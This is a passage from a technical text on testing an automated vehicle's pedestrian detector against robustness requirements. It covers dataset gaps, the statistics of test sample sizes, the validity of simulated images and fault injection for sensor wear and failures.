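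The labels also need requirements, because testers measure the detector against them. RQ14 requires each box to contain the whole pedestrian. If a label cuts off an arm, a detector that reproduces the label can pass the test while breaching the 50-centimetre position limit. RQ15 allows a box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. This limit is strict at a distance. With the camera assumed below, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 14 pixels at 50 metres, so the box may be only one pixel too wide.

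### What the JAAD videos could and could not support

The public data set is JAAD, a collection of street videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. The table gives the assessment by Gauerhof and colleagues.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RQ5: UK crossings | Not met | No UK locations and no pelican crossings |
| RQ6: UK pedestrians | Not met | No people with disabilities, too little ethnic variety, no umbrellas or waterproofs |
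| RQ7: sensor format | Met | Resolution compatible with Ego's camera |
| RQ8: sensor position | Met | Cameras just below the mirror, where Ego's is just above it |
| RQ9, RQ10: environment and pedestrians | Partly met | Some rain and snow, but no fog, no variation in the sun's position and nobody running |
| RQ11: distances | Not met | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
| RQ12: occlusion | Partly met | Some people behind gates or cars, but too few |
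| RQ13: failures | Not met | No images that show the effects of failures |
| RQ14 to RQ16: labels | Unknown | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| RQ17: balance | Unknown | No control over the number of examples of each feature |

The verdict on RQ7 looks too generous. The requirement exists because lenses differ in distortion, darkening towards the corners and colour fringing, but the assessment compares only resolution. The same paper later notes that JAAD's footage came from consumer video cameras, not the kind of sensor normally fitted to automated vehicles.

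The researchers measured the trained network's log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of its miss rates at several false-alarm rates, usually from one per hundred images to one per image. It was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

How far away is a pedestrian of 50 pixels? In a simple pinhole model of a camera, an object of height H at distance d appears h pixels tall, where

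h = f·H/d and f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2)

Here W is the image width in pixels and θ is the horizontal field of view. Ego's images are 1,280 pixels wide. The paper does not state the field of view, but if it is 50°, then f is about 1,372 pixels, and an adult of 1.75 metres appears 1,372 × 1.75/50 ≈ 48 pixels tall at 50 metres, just below the smallest size in the evaluation. A child of 1.2 metres would be 33 pixels tall.

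The next table lists these distances alongside the published miss rates. Each is the distance at which Ego's camera would produce an image of that size. The actual distances in JAAD may differ because its cameras may have had different lenses.

| Height in pixels | Distance of a 1.75 m adult | Fully visible | More than 75% hidden | Fully visible, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 48–32 m | 46.78% | 62.18% | 39.30% |
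| 75–100 | 32–24 m | 20.22% | 36.49% | 13.78% |
| 100–200 | 24–12 m | 7.96% | 25.72% | 9.08% |
| 200–400 | 12–6 m | 7.47% | 19.05% | 4.44% |
| 400–600 | 6–4 m | 10.76% | 31.03% | No figure |

The evaluation stops just short of the distance at which RQ1 applies, and the miss rate at 50 metres is probably higher than 46.78%. Like average precision, this figure combines several confidence settings, so it is not directly comparable with the limit in RQ1.1. Even so, the network is far from adequate. A higher-resolution camera might help more than further training. Doubling the resolution would make the adult at 50 metres 96 pixels tall, which falls in a height band where the miss rate is 20.22%.

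The lower miss rate for small pedestrians in snow does not show that the detector tolerates snow. The snow in these videos lies on the ground and none is falling, so the air is clear, and dark clothing may stand out better against a white road. The snow images may also come from easier scenes, because JAAD covers only five locations and most of the videos come from one of them. For pedestrians of 100 to 200 pixels, the miss rate is higher in snow at every level of occlusion.

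### SMIRK: a full set of evidence for a very small domain

SMIRK's developers avoided these gaps by choosing an ODD they could cover completely. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road between open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and no dirt on the sensors. A radar detects objects on a collision course, and a network then uses the camera image to check whether the object is a pedestrian.

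*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists four robustness requirements. The first is RQ2, almost word for word. The others require the component to identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance. None of the four concerns component failures, so SMIRK has no equivalent of RQ3. The Swedish research institute RISE, which maintains the software, puts compliance with ISO 26262 outside the project's scope and assumes that the surrounding development process fulfils it. That assumption would cover hardware faults, but it does not establish that the network can find a pedestrian in a damaged image. Only one data requirement resembles RQ3. It calls for examples of identified failure modes, but the scripts that generated the data vary only the pedestrian or object and its movement, so they produce no such examples.

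The simulator has eight human characters, and the developers ran 616 scenarios with each. They trained the network on three characters, used two more for internal tests, and kept the last three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification. A separate team did that verification on 208,884 images.

The component also contains an anomaly detector, which is supposed to stop the car from braking for cones and boxes. It compresses the part of the image around a detection to 1,024 numbers and reconstructs that part from them. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the detection as unlike the training data and rejects it.

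| Verification result | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network meets the limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, which raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The developers report meeting all requirements, and they examine children separately as the most troublesome group.

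Judging by the published figures, the construction worker is probably a bigger problem. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 are of the child and at most 87 are of the businesswoman, so at least 2,591 must be of the construction worker. The worker appears in about 29,000 of those images, which gives a miss rate of about 9%, above the 7% limit that the component meets on average. Without the anomaly detector, the network missed the worker at most 54 times. The anomaly detector was trained without any images of construction workers and apparently treats them as anomalies. It should not, because the component has to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

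The consequences could be worse than one would expect from the 9% figure, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one rejected frame can cancel braking for the rest of the approach. In the system tests, however, SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker.

Those 25 scenarios represent 2,430 combinations. They cannot cover every pair of levels, although the developers state that they do, because six characters and five directions of movement alone form 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ends in a collision at 15.99 m/s. The car started 20 metres away at 16 m/s, so it had about a second to brake, and the paper does not explain why it lost almost no speed. In the other collision, the car started 15 metres away and braked from 11 to 3.1 m/s.

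SMIRK's camera has a resolution of 752 pixels across a 45° field of view, so an adult between 50 and 80 metres away is only 20 to 32 pixels tall. At those distances, the network missed 45 pedestrians in 65,330 images, or 0.07%. On JAAD's footage of real streets, the earlier network had a log-average miss rate of 46.78% for people more than twice that size. The networks and the measures differ, but the scenes probably account for most of the gap. SMIRK's developers saw barely any variation in the simulated background apart from moving clouds, and nothing in the simulation other than the pedestrians looks like a person.

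### How many trials a limit requires

The earlier limit allows the detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians for the whole approach. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Testers who observe 299 such encounters without a miss can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

If the same limit applies separately to each of the 1,728 combinations of stop-sign features from earlier, testers need 1,728 × 299 = 516,672 encounters. Even then, each combination has a 5% chance of passing when its true rate is at the limit. To be 95% confident that no such combination passes, testers need 1,040 encounters for each, or about 1.8 million in total.

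These tests also reject good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing in all 1,728 regions, it would need a miss rate of about one in ten million. A test plan that tolerates a few misses is fairer, but takes longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for the 1% limit | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
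|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

Testers have to choose the row in advance. If they plan for 299 encounters, see a miss and then extend the test to 473, the detector has had two chances to pass, and the confidence is lower than 95%. A failure can reduce confidence much more under Bayesian methods, which start from an assessor's prior beliefs about the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives a case in which a single failure reduces the assessor's confidence to zero and no number of later successes can restore it.

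Retraining creates a further difficulty because the earlier encounters tested a different model. Developers can easily run the new model on the old recordings, but if they have studied the failures in those recordings and trained the model to avoid them, the recordings are no longer an independent test. SMIRK's separate verification data and team protect against this only for the first verification attempt.

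### Frames are not trials

At 30 frames a second, 299 consecutive video frames last about ten seconds and may show a single pedestrian, in one coat, against one background. Such frames are an extreme example of dependent events. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that the usual statistical models assume independent events and a constant failure rate, and that software updates or a changing environment can invalidate these assumptions.

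If m frames from one encounter have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average miss rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. For the 45 frames of a 1.5-second approach and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. With a correlation of 1, it is one, however long the video.

It is safer to count encounters than frames, and to define a failure by its effect on the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. The relevant failure is a run of fourteen misses, which a per-frame average does not measure.

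Encounters can be related too. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from 1,888 scenarios, of which 1,848 contain one of three characters. The scenarios are a reasonable sample for a claim about the effect of distance or walking angle, but for a claim about people of any appearance, the sample size is three. Even if all three characters had been handled successfully, the upper limit on the share of characters that cause trouble would be 63%, and one of the three did cause trouble. Similarly, JAAD's thousands of frames amount to five observations of location.

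Dependence also affects how developers split their data. If neighbouring frames end up in both the training and the test set, the network can score well on scenes it has practically memorised. SMIRK's developers kept all the frames of a sequence in the same set. To support a claim about performance in new places, developers would also have to keep whole locations out of the training data.

### Exposure, pooling and partitions

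Random sampling on public roads records each condition about as often as it occurs. If fog accounts for 2% of encounters, a random sample of 299 contains about six in fog. Six successes out of six support an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate in fog, although 299 successes out of 299 support a limit of 1% on the average miss rate across all conditions. To collect 299 encounters in fog this way, testers would need almost 15,000 encounters in total.

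Testers can instead test each region separately and weight the measured miss rates by exposure, as in the earlier example with clear weather, rain and fog. This uses test time efficiently, but testers then also need evidence for each region's share of encounters.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, take this approach further. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how reliably the model classifies inputs within each cell, and weight the cells by how often the system will encounter them. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. They demonstrate the method on simplified case studies, but it is hard to see how it could work directly on camera frames. One of Ego's frames consists of 3.7 million numbers, so halving the range of each would produce 2 to the power of 3.7 million cells.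 Engineers would instead have to define the cells by weather, distance and similar attributes, and each cell would need a few hundred encounters.

They can reduce that number by pooling evidence across regions. Combining all 1,728 regions into one test brings the total back to 299 encounters, but supports only a claim about average performance across them. A compromise is to assume that a detector performs similarly in similar regions. For example, if it works in light and heavy rain, it will probably work in moderate rain.

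ALONSO, the method from *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, uses a Gaussian process to choose which weather settings to test. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements and estimates its own uncertainty. ALONSO measures the detector at the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about where the detector fails, and repeats this until few settings remain in doubt. For combinations of three weather factors, this took 69 measurements on average, instead of 729. In 188 of 190 runs, it misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings as passing and at most 5% of the passing settings as failing.

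The other two runs show the risk of pooling. In each, a detector failed at only a few settings (six in one run, thirteen in the other), and ALONSO wrongly passed one of those settings. The smoothness assumption can hide small, isolated weaknesses, and RQ2 makes no exception for small regions. Pooling therefore works best for gradual changes, such as thickening fog. It is a poor basis for claims about categories, since results for pedestrians in business suits did not predict SMIRK's results for the construction worker.

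### Whether simulated images count as evidence

Simulation could supply hundreds of encounters in every region at low cost. Developers who test on synthetic images have to show that success there predicts success on the road. They don't have to show this if they use synthetic images only for training and test on real ones, because the test result is then valid however artificial the training images look.

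Outside driving, *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) compares synthetic and real test results for a network trained only on synthetic pictures of industrial parts. The network found 98.54% of objects in synthetic images but 75.49% in real ones, so it missed about 1.5 objects per hundred in the synthetic test and 24.5 in the real one. The paper describes this as successful transfer, which is fair for a training method. As safety evidence, though, the synthetic test would have understated the miss rate by a factor of seventeen.

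Results for traffic scenes are similar. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly outperform detectors trained on clear weather in real fog. Errors in the estimated depth of each scene, which determines how much fog to add, may partly explain this. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. Detectors trained only on data from the CARLA driving simulator performed poorly on real recordings, and improved almost linearly as the share of real training data rose. *BodyBridge* (2026) ranks five ways of generating images of road users by how much each one lowers detection performance, relative to training on real images alone.

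These experiments concern training, so they are indirect evidence about testing. But they show that networks respond to differences between real and synthetic images, even when the images look plausible. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, attributes the gap to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background complexity and scene composition. SMIRK's simulator is weak on at least the last two.

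For the driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues turn the problem into two requirements that a reviewer can check. The detector's average performance on real and synthetic data must differ by less than a threshold, and the distributions of its internal neurons' activity on the two must be similar to within a second threshold. A team of experts sets both thresholds. The two data sets must also match in other respects, such as the proportion of each kind of weather.

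The second requirement is needed because a detector can have the same average error rate in simulation and on the road but fail in different cases. It might miss 5% of pedestrians in both, but only children in the simulator and only people with umbrellas on the road. Similar neuron activity makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) argues that neither realistic appearance nor similarity to real images proves that a system relies on the same evidence in simulation as on the road. It also cites findings that image-quality measures do not consistently track how perception behaves.

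Developers also need real fog images to compare with the synthetic ones, but they turned to the simulator because they had too few. They can still use a modest real sample to calibrate the simulation, then use the simulation to test the settings between those sampled. If they have no real images of a condition, simulated results can reveal weaknesses in the detector but cannot show that it meets RQ2 in that condition.

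Test tracks are an intermediate option, with a real camera and controlled conditions but few backgrounds. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues for the French PRISSMA project, divides the evidence among simulation, controlled tests, open-road tests and audits. It also summarises the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which set separate requirements for normal traffic, critical situations, the boundaries of the ODD and failures. None of those requirements mentions AI components, so a manufacturer has to work out what evidence a learned detector needs.

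### Recent measurements across weather, light and place

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from the public data set BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another, ACDC. The table gives the share of labelled people that two of the detectors found.

| Condition | People in test set | YOLO11m | Faster R-CNN |
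|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 55% | 59% |
| Fog | 238 | 45% | 53% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 42% | 48% |
| Snow | 778 | 47% | 56% |
| Night | 829 | 36% | 39% |

Both detectors miss more than 40% of people even on a clear day. Many of those people may be far away or partly hidden, so the figures are not miss rates at 50 metres. YOLO11m also makes fewer false detections than Faster R-CNN in every condition, which partly explains why it finds fewer people.

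The study's headline figures are less useful for a pedestrian requirement. YOLO11m's average precision for people falls by 10% in fog, but its average over cars, buses, trucks and people does not fall. The overall average is maintained largely because the detector does better in fog on buses, of which the fog images contain only 23.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the change in environment alone, but the cameras, places and labelling changed along with the weather, so their experiment cannot establish this. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with images of the same scenes in normal conditions. A fairer comparison would label those images and test the detectors on them too. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a detector trained only on clear days should not be assumed to meet RQ2 in rain or fog. They don't show how well a detector would do after training on such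 weather.

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* isolates the effect of weather by editing different conditions into the same 7,481 street images. At half intensity, its fog corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, the lower limit in the illustrative ODD for Ego. The requirement is an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, of at least 0.65. Of 4,201 weather settings, YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007, Faster R-CNN in 2,266 and RT-DETR-L in 489.

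The detector that scored best in clear weather was not always the best in bad weather. In half-intensity fog and the lowest light, YOLO11s was the only one of the three detectors to fail. Predictions of where a detector would pass were wrong 34.5% of the time when based on another detector's results, compared with 0.95% when based on its own. Evidence for RQ2 therefore does not apply to a supplier's replacement network, even if that network scores higher on a standard benchmark.

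These results apply only to vehicles. The requirement of 0.65 is lenient, because a detector with no false detections could meet it while missing 52% of vehicles. The weather is also synthetic, so the counts are better evidence of differences between detectors than of performance in real fog.

Place has received the least attention. The same paper tests how well its results transfer to new images from drives it has already sampled. With no measurements on the new image, ALONSO correctly predicted whether the detector would pass in 77.76% of weather settings, and four measurements raised this to 81.95%. Even with four measurements, it wrongly predicted a pass in 16% of the settings in which the detector failed. These images all came from familiar routes, so they don't show whether the results would hold on a new route in natural weather. For Ego, whose ODD covers the whole UK, developers would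 have to sample many separate towns and count each one as a single observation of place.

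## Testing performance under component failures

Ordinary driving data, such as the JAAD videos, contain too few component failures to test RQ3. Testers usually solve this problem with fault injection. They introduce a known fault into a working system, or imitate the fault's effect on the data, and measure how the output changes.

### How fault injection works

For the scratched lens in RQ3a, the procedure has five steps:

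1. Take one defined failure from the specification, with its severity limit. Here the limit is a 10% loss of contrast on a test chart.
2. Model its effect. The model can be software that turns a clean image into the one a scratched lens would have produced, or it can be an actual scratched lens.
3. Apply the model to the test scenes at several severities, from none to well beyond the limit.
4. At each severity, measure the quantities in RQ1, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian.
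5. Find the highest severity at which the detector still meets RQ1, and compare it with the limit.

The scale in step 3 has to be measurable, like the severity limit. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), a guide by engineers from the US car industry, gives an example for a vehicle detector: motion blur must stay below 20 pixels, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares an image with a clean reference, must be at least 30 decibels. In an ordinary 8-bit image, 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Both limits are measurable, but meeting them does not show that the task is still possible. With the camera assumed earlier for Ego, a pedestrian at 50 metres is 14 pixels wide, so 20 pixels of blur would be wider than the person.

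The severity of dirt on the camera depends on its position as well as its amount, so testers have to vary both. The same pedestrian takes up about 0.05% of Ego's image. An opaque spot of that size does no harm in the sky but can hide the person completely if it is in the wrong place. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* presents FADE, a method that searches for harmful fault settings. It keeps the variants of each fault that most increase the risk of collision or push the car furthest from the path it takes without the fault. This finds more safety violations than the same number of random settings. Because FADE looks for bad cases, its counts do not indicate how often such cases occur on the road.

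FADE also runs every scenario without the fault and discards those in which the car already fails. Testers need this comparison to tell whether the fault caused the violation. For RQ3, though, testers should record the discarded scenarios as breaches of RQ2, because they are still part of the ODD in which the car has to work.

### A severity curve and a pass limit

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) measures how detection accuracy changes when a lidar is partly blocked. BEVFusion is a detector that combines camera images and lidar points into a shared overhead map of the surroundings. The researchers ran it on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, and randomly removed a share of the lidar points without retraining the network. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100.

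| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar with clean cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 70% | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

If the requirement is a score of at least 60, the combined detector passes with 70% of the points removed and fails with 80%. Linear interpolation gives a limit of about 78%, but the specification should state only 70% unless testers measure the levels in between. Lidar alone passes at 30% and fails at 60%.

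If the requirement were 65, the combined detector would pass at 30% and fail at 60%. RQ3 doesn't allow performance below RQ1, so a failure can reduce the detector's performance only by the amount it normally exceeds the requirement. If a team sets RQ1 at the level its healthy detector just reaches, any performance lost to wear will make the detector fail RQ3.

The 70% result does not yet support a claim about pedestrians, because the score averages over ten kinds of object at many distances. If a distant pedestrian reflects only five lidar points, removing 70% of points at random removes all five in 17% of frames, and removing 90% does so in 59%. In one example with 90% removed, the lidar-only detector missed an object and found it five samples later, when it was closer. The data set has two samples a second, so the delay was 2.5 seconds, during which Ego would travel 42 metres at 60 km/h.

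Random removal is also a poor model of fog, because fog affects distant objects most. The fog model of Possenti and colleagues multiplies the strength of a lidar return from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ is the density of the fog and the visibility is 3.912/σ. At a visibility of 100 metres, a return from 25 metres keeps 14% of its strength, and one from 50 metres keeps 2%.

### Where degraded data come from

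Corrupting existing images is the easiest way to get test data for camera faults. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns to ordinary camera images. For dirt, its software divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and places random patches in each cell, making them stronger where the scene is bright. Kumar and colleagues instead take the outlines of real dirt from another data set and blur the scene inside them. This imitates a fogged lens quite well, but not thick mud, which would block the light altogether.

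Physical models start from the cause of the damage. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test tool for software that maps a robot's surroundings, calculates motion blur from speed and exposure time, and cracks from the force of an impact and the strength of the glass. From its mildest crack level to its worst, the force rises from 300 to 600 newtons while the breaking threshold falls from 400 to 250. Because both change between levels, an engineer could not assign a cracked lens to a level by measuring only one quantity. *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018) uses the measured blur of a real lens to calculate how the image changes when heat expands the lens holder and shifts the focus.

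Testing with worn or soiled hardware avoids the problem of modelling faults but provides few independent samples. A thousand frames taken through one scratched lens show only one pattern of scratches, so supporting a claim about scratched lenses in general requires testing many of them.

Recordings of failures in service would show which faults occur together and in what weather, but they are scarce. Possenti and colleagues find that public data sets concentrate on bad weather and contain few labelled hardware or software faults. A field recording also lacks a clean copy of the same scene, so testers can measure the miss rate but not how much of it the fault caused. WoodScape, a data set from the supplier Valeo, does include images from cameras with real dirt on them, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) warns that two people may assign the same dirt to different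 severity levels, which makes the scale itself uncertain.

### Validating a wear model

A wear model is adequate for testing RQ3 if the detector performs at least as badly on the modelled images as on images from a worn lens of the same measured severity, even if the modelled images do not look convincing. To check this, testers can mount a clean and a worn camera side by side and record the same pedestrians. They then apply the model to the clean recording, at the contrast loss measured on the worn lens, and compare the detector's misses and position errors on the modelled recording with those on the worn camera's recording.

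Two clean cameras also differ slightly, so the comparison needs a baseline. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, has a suitable design. The researchers first recorded with clean covers on both cameras to measure the difference between the cameras and the normal variation from frame to frame. They then fitted covers with engraved scratches, designed using only public recordings. In conditions that favoured the attack, the scratches shifted the estimated distances by much more than the normal variation. Because the researchers designed the scratches to mislead the network, the size of the effect is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary wear. But the effect was stronger at night, within the beam of oncoming headlights, so a wear model checked only by day remains unvalidated for night driving.

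A weaker kind of validation compares many networks at once. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on real bad-weather images with their scores on artificially corrupted clear-weather images.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
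|---|---|---|
| All 15 types, averaged | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, though not for every type of corruption. The proxy is weak for fog, where a correlation of 0.349 means that scores in synthetic fog account for only 12% of the variation in networks' scores in real fog. RQ3 is harder to test with synthetic images because it sets an absolute limit for one detector. Even if the correlation were perfect, every network could score 20 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones.

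A team can use an unvalidated model to find weak points and to decide which worn parts to test first. Possenti and colleagues, for example, have released a toolkit with 94 injection routines for cameras, lidar and radar, most with four levels from "mild" to "extreme". They have not calibrated the levels against degraded hardware, and they advise users to treat the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. A team therefore can't use such results to claim that the detector tolerates a 10% loss of contrast. That claim requires tests with worn lenses at the limit. If those tests are impractical, the team can treat wear as a reason for the component to withdraw.

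### Measured effects of sensor faults

FADE injected 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults into Baidu Apollo, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar. It tested each fault in 100 simulated scenarios and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for some of these faults.

| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
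| Camera turned | 0.6 |
| Dust on the camera lens | 1.8 |
| Object covering part of the camera lens | 25.8 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar beams lost | 60.8 |
| Rain, snow or dirt on the lidar | 85.8 |
| Lidar moved | 90.6 |
| Lidar turned | 95.0 |

Apollo tolerates a turned camera because it takes the positions of objects mainly from the lidar. This result does not apply to Ego, which has to measure position with its stereo camera. The counts also depend on how severe each fault could become during the search, so they do not rank the faults that cars suffer in service.

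FADE's definition of a violation includes collisions, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. Detecting the fault and stopping safely at the roadside would therefore count as a violation. This makes the test suitable for a requirement like RQ3a, under which the car drives on as normal, but under RQ3c the same stop could be the correct response.

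The developers then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar by hand and shone a bright torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the violations recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the turned lidar and 92% with the strong light. This is good evidence that many of the simulated violations are genuine. But the developers selected only cases that had failed in simulation. They did not test whether scenarios that passed in simulation would also pass on the vehicle, and a safety argument needs that evidence.

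Kumar and colleagues report that, in tests of soiling, blurred patches reduced the score of a camera-only detector from 35.6 to 20.9. The score of the combined camera-lidar detector fell only from 68.5 to 65.7 because the lidar masked most of the effect.

Published tests of miscalibration often begin at a severity that Ego could not tolerate. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) disturb the alignment of camera and lidar by 1, 2 and 5 degrees, together with a small shift. Even one degree is well above the 0.57 degrees that would use up Ego's position allowance at 50 metres. The mildest camera delay in the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues is 0.1 seconds, during which Ego travels 1.7 metres. The usual score, average precision on nuScenes, hides such errors because it combines four distance limits, the loosest of which counts detections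 up to four metres from the object.

Severity levels also differ between benchmarks. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses three levels for faults such as lost lidar beams and misalignment, Possenti and colleagues use four, and Zhang and colleagues use five for weather. Readers therefore can't interpret a pass at "level 3" without knowing the physical quantity that level represents.

### Training for missing and degraded data

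A detector whose training samples always include lidar data may learn to depend on it. To prevent this, developers can use modality dropout, which blanks out one sensor in a random share of the training samples. Zhang and colleagues compared BEVFusion without dropout, with plain dropout, and with dropout plus their own addition, Grace-BEV, which has a separate path that places objects on the map from camera images alone and learns how much weight to give that path.

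| Condition | No dropout | Plain dropout | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| All six cameras lost | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |
| Lidar view reduced to 120° | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |

Without dropout, the detector detects nothing when the lidar fails, although all six cameras still work. Plain dropout improves this slightly, but it lowers the score by 10.8 points when all sensors work and worsens performance when the cameras fail. Grace-BEV avoids these drawbacks and adds only about 0.05 milliseconds of computing time on a data-centre processor. However, its training is more complicated, with three phases that start from a camera-only detector. Training everything in a single phase reduced the score with all sensors working to 41.6.

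Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, about the same as a separate camera-only detector (32.6) and less than half of the normal score. This could meet a requirement for lower performance, like RQ3b, if the vehicle slows down enough. It does not meet RQ3a, which requires full performance.

*MambaFusion* (2026) also uses dropout, and its detector keeps 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. These percentages do not support the paper's claim that the detector preserves essential safety margins, because they do not measure whether it would still find a pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

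Developers can also train on images with artificial scratches, dirt or blur. If the same software produces the training and test images, the network may learn the peculiarities of that software, so the test should use a different wear model or real worn lenses. If artificial dirt completely hides a pedestrian but the label remains, training rewards the network for guessing, which may increase false detections.

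Image restoration leaves the detector unchanged and repairs its input images, for example by sharpening them or filling in the area behind a scratch. This takes time, and Ego travels 56 centimetres during each frame of delay. Restoration also cannot recover light that never reached the sensor. A program that fills a dirty patch to match its surroundings may paint empty road over a pedestrian. Developers therefore have to test the restoration software together with the detector, on clean images as well as damaged ones, rather than rely on how good the restored images look.

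### Redundant sensors and common causes

A second sensor can cover for the first only if the two do not fail together. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that 2% of encounters happen in fog. (The figures are invented.) Each sensor's average miss rate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.89%

If the sensors failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian in 0.89% × 0.89% ≈ 0.008% of encounters. But fog affects both at once. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the actual rate is

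0.98 × (0.5%)² + 0.02 × (20%)² ≈ 0.082%

This is ten times higher, and 97% of the double misses happen in fog, where the car misses one pedestrian in 25. Fog also varies in density. If each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in thin fog and 35% in thick fog, and the two are equally common, double misses in fog rise from 4% to 6.25% of pedestrians, even though each sensor still misses 20% on average.

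Ferreira and Fallahi combine overlapping sensors using 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the sensors' contributions to a task. Two sensors at 0.7 give 0.91. They state that this is only a rule for combining scores, although it resembles a calculation with independent probabilities, and that engineers must model common causes separately.

In simulated weather tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion scores 56.2 with no cameras but only 0.5 in the heaviest snow, which disturbs both camera and lidar. In the second-heaviest snow it scores 7.0, while CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar, scores 11.9. The networks differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a badly degraded camera can be worse than none.

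Common causes other than weather include strong light, which can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same moment. FADE's developers found that this combination considerably increased the number of violations. Possenti and colleagues add that a software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines them. Their toolkit treats each sensor's data separately, so testers themselves have to schedule matching faults for all the sensors to imitate a common cause.

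More hardware also means more failures. If each of three sensors fails on average once in 10,000 hours, one of them fails about every 3,300 hours. Each sensor's failure needs its own entry in the specification and its own tests.

### Faults in weights and activations

The bit flips described earlier can affect the network's activations, which are the intermediate results for one frame, as well as its stored parameters, called weights. Besides radiation, *AFarePart* (2025) lists causes such as voltage dips and electromagnetic interference. A flipped bit in an activation disturbs one frame, and RQ1.1 allows one miss in five. One in a weight, however, remains until the computer reloads the network, and may cause the same miss in every frame.

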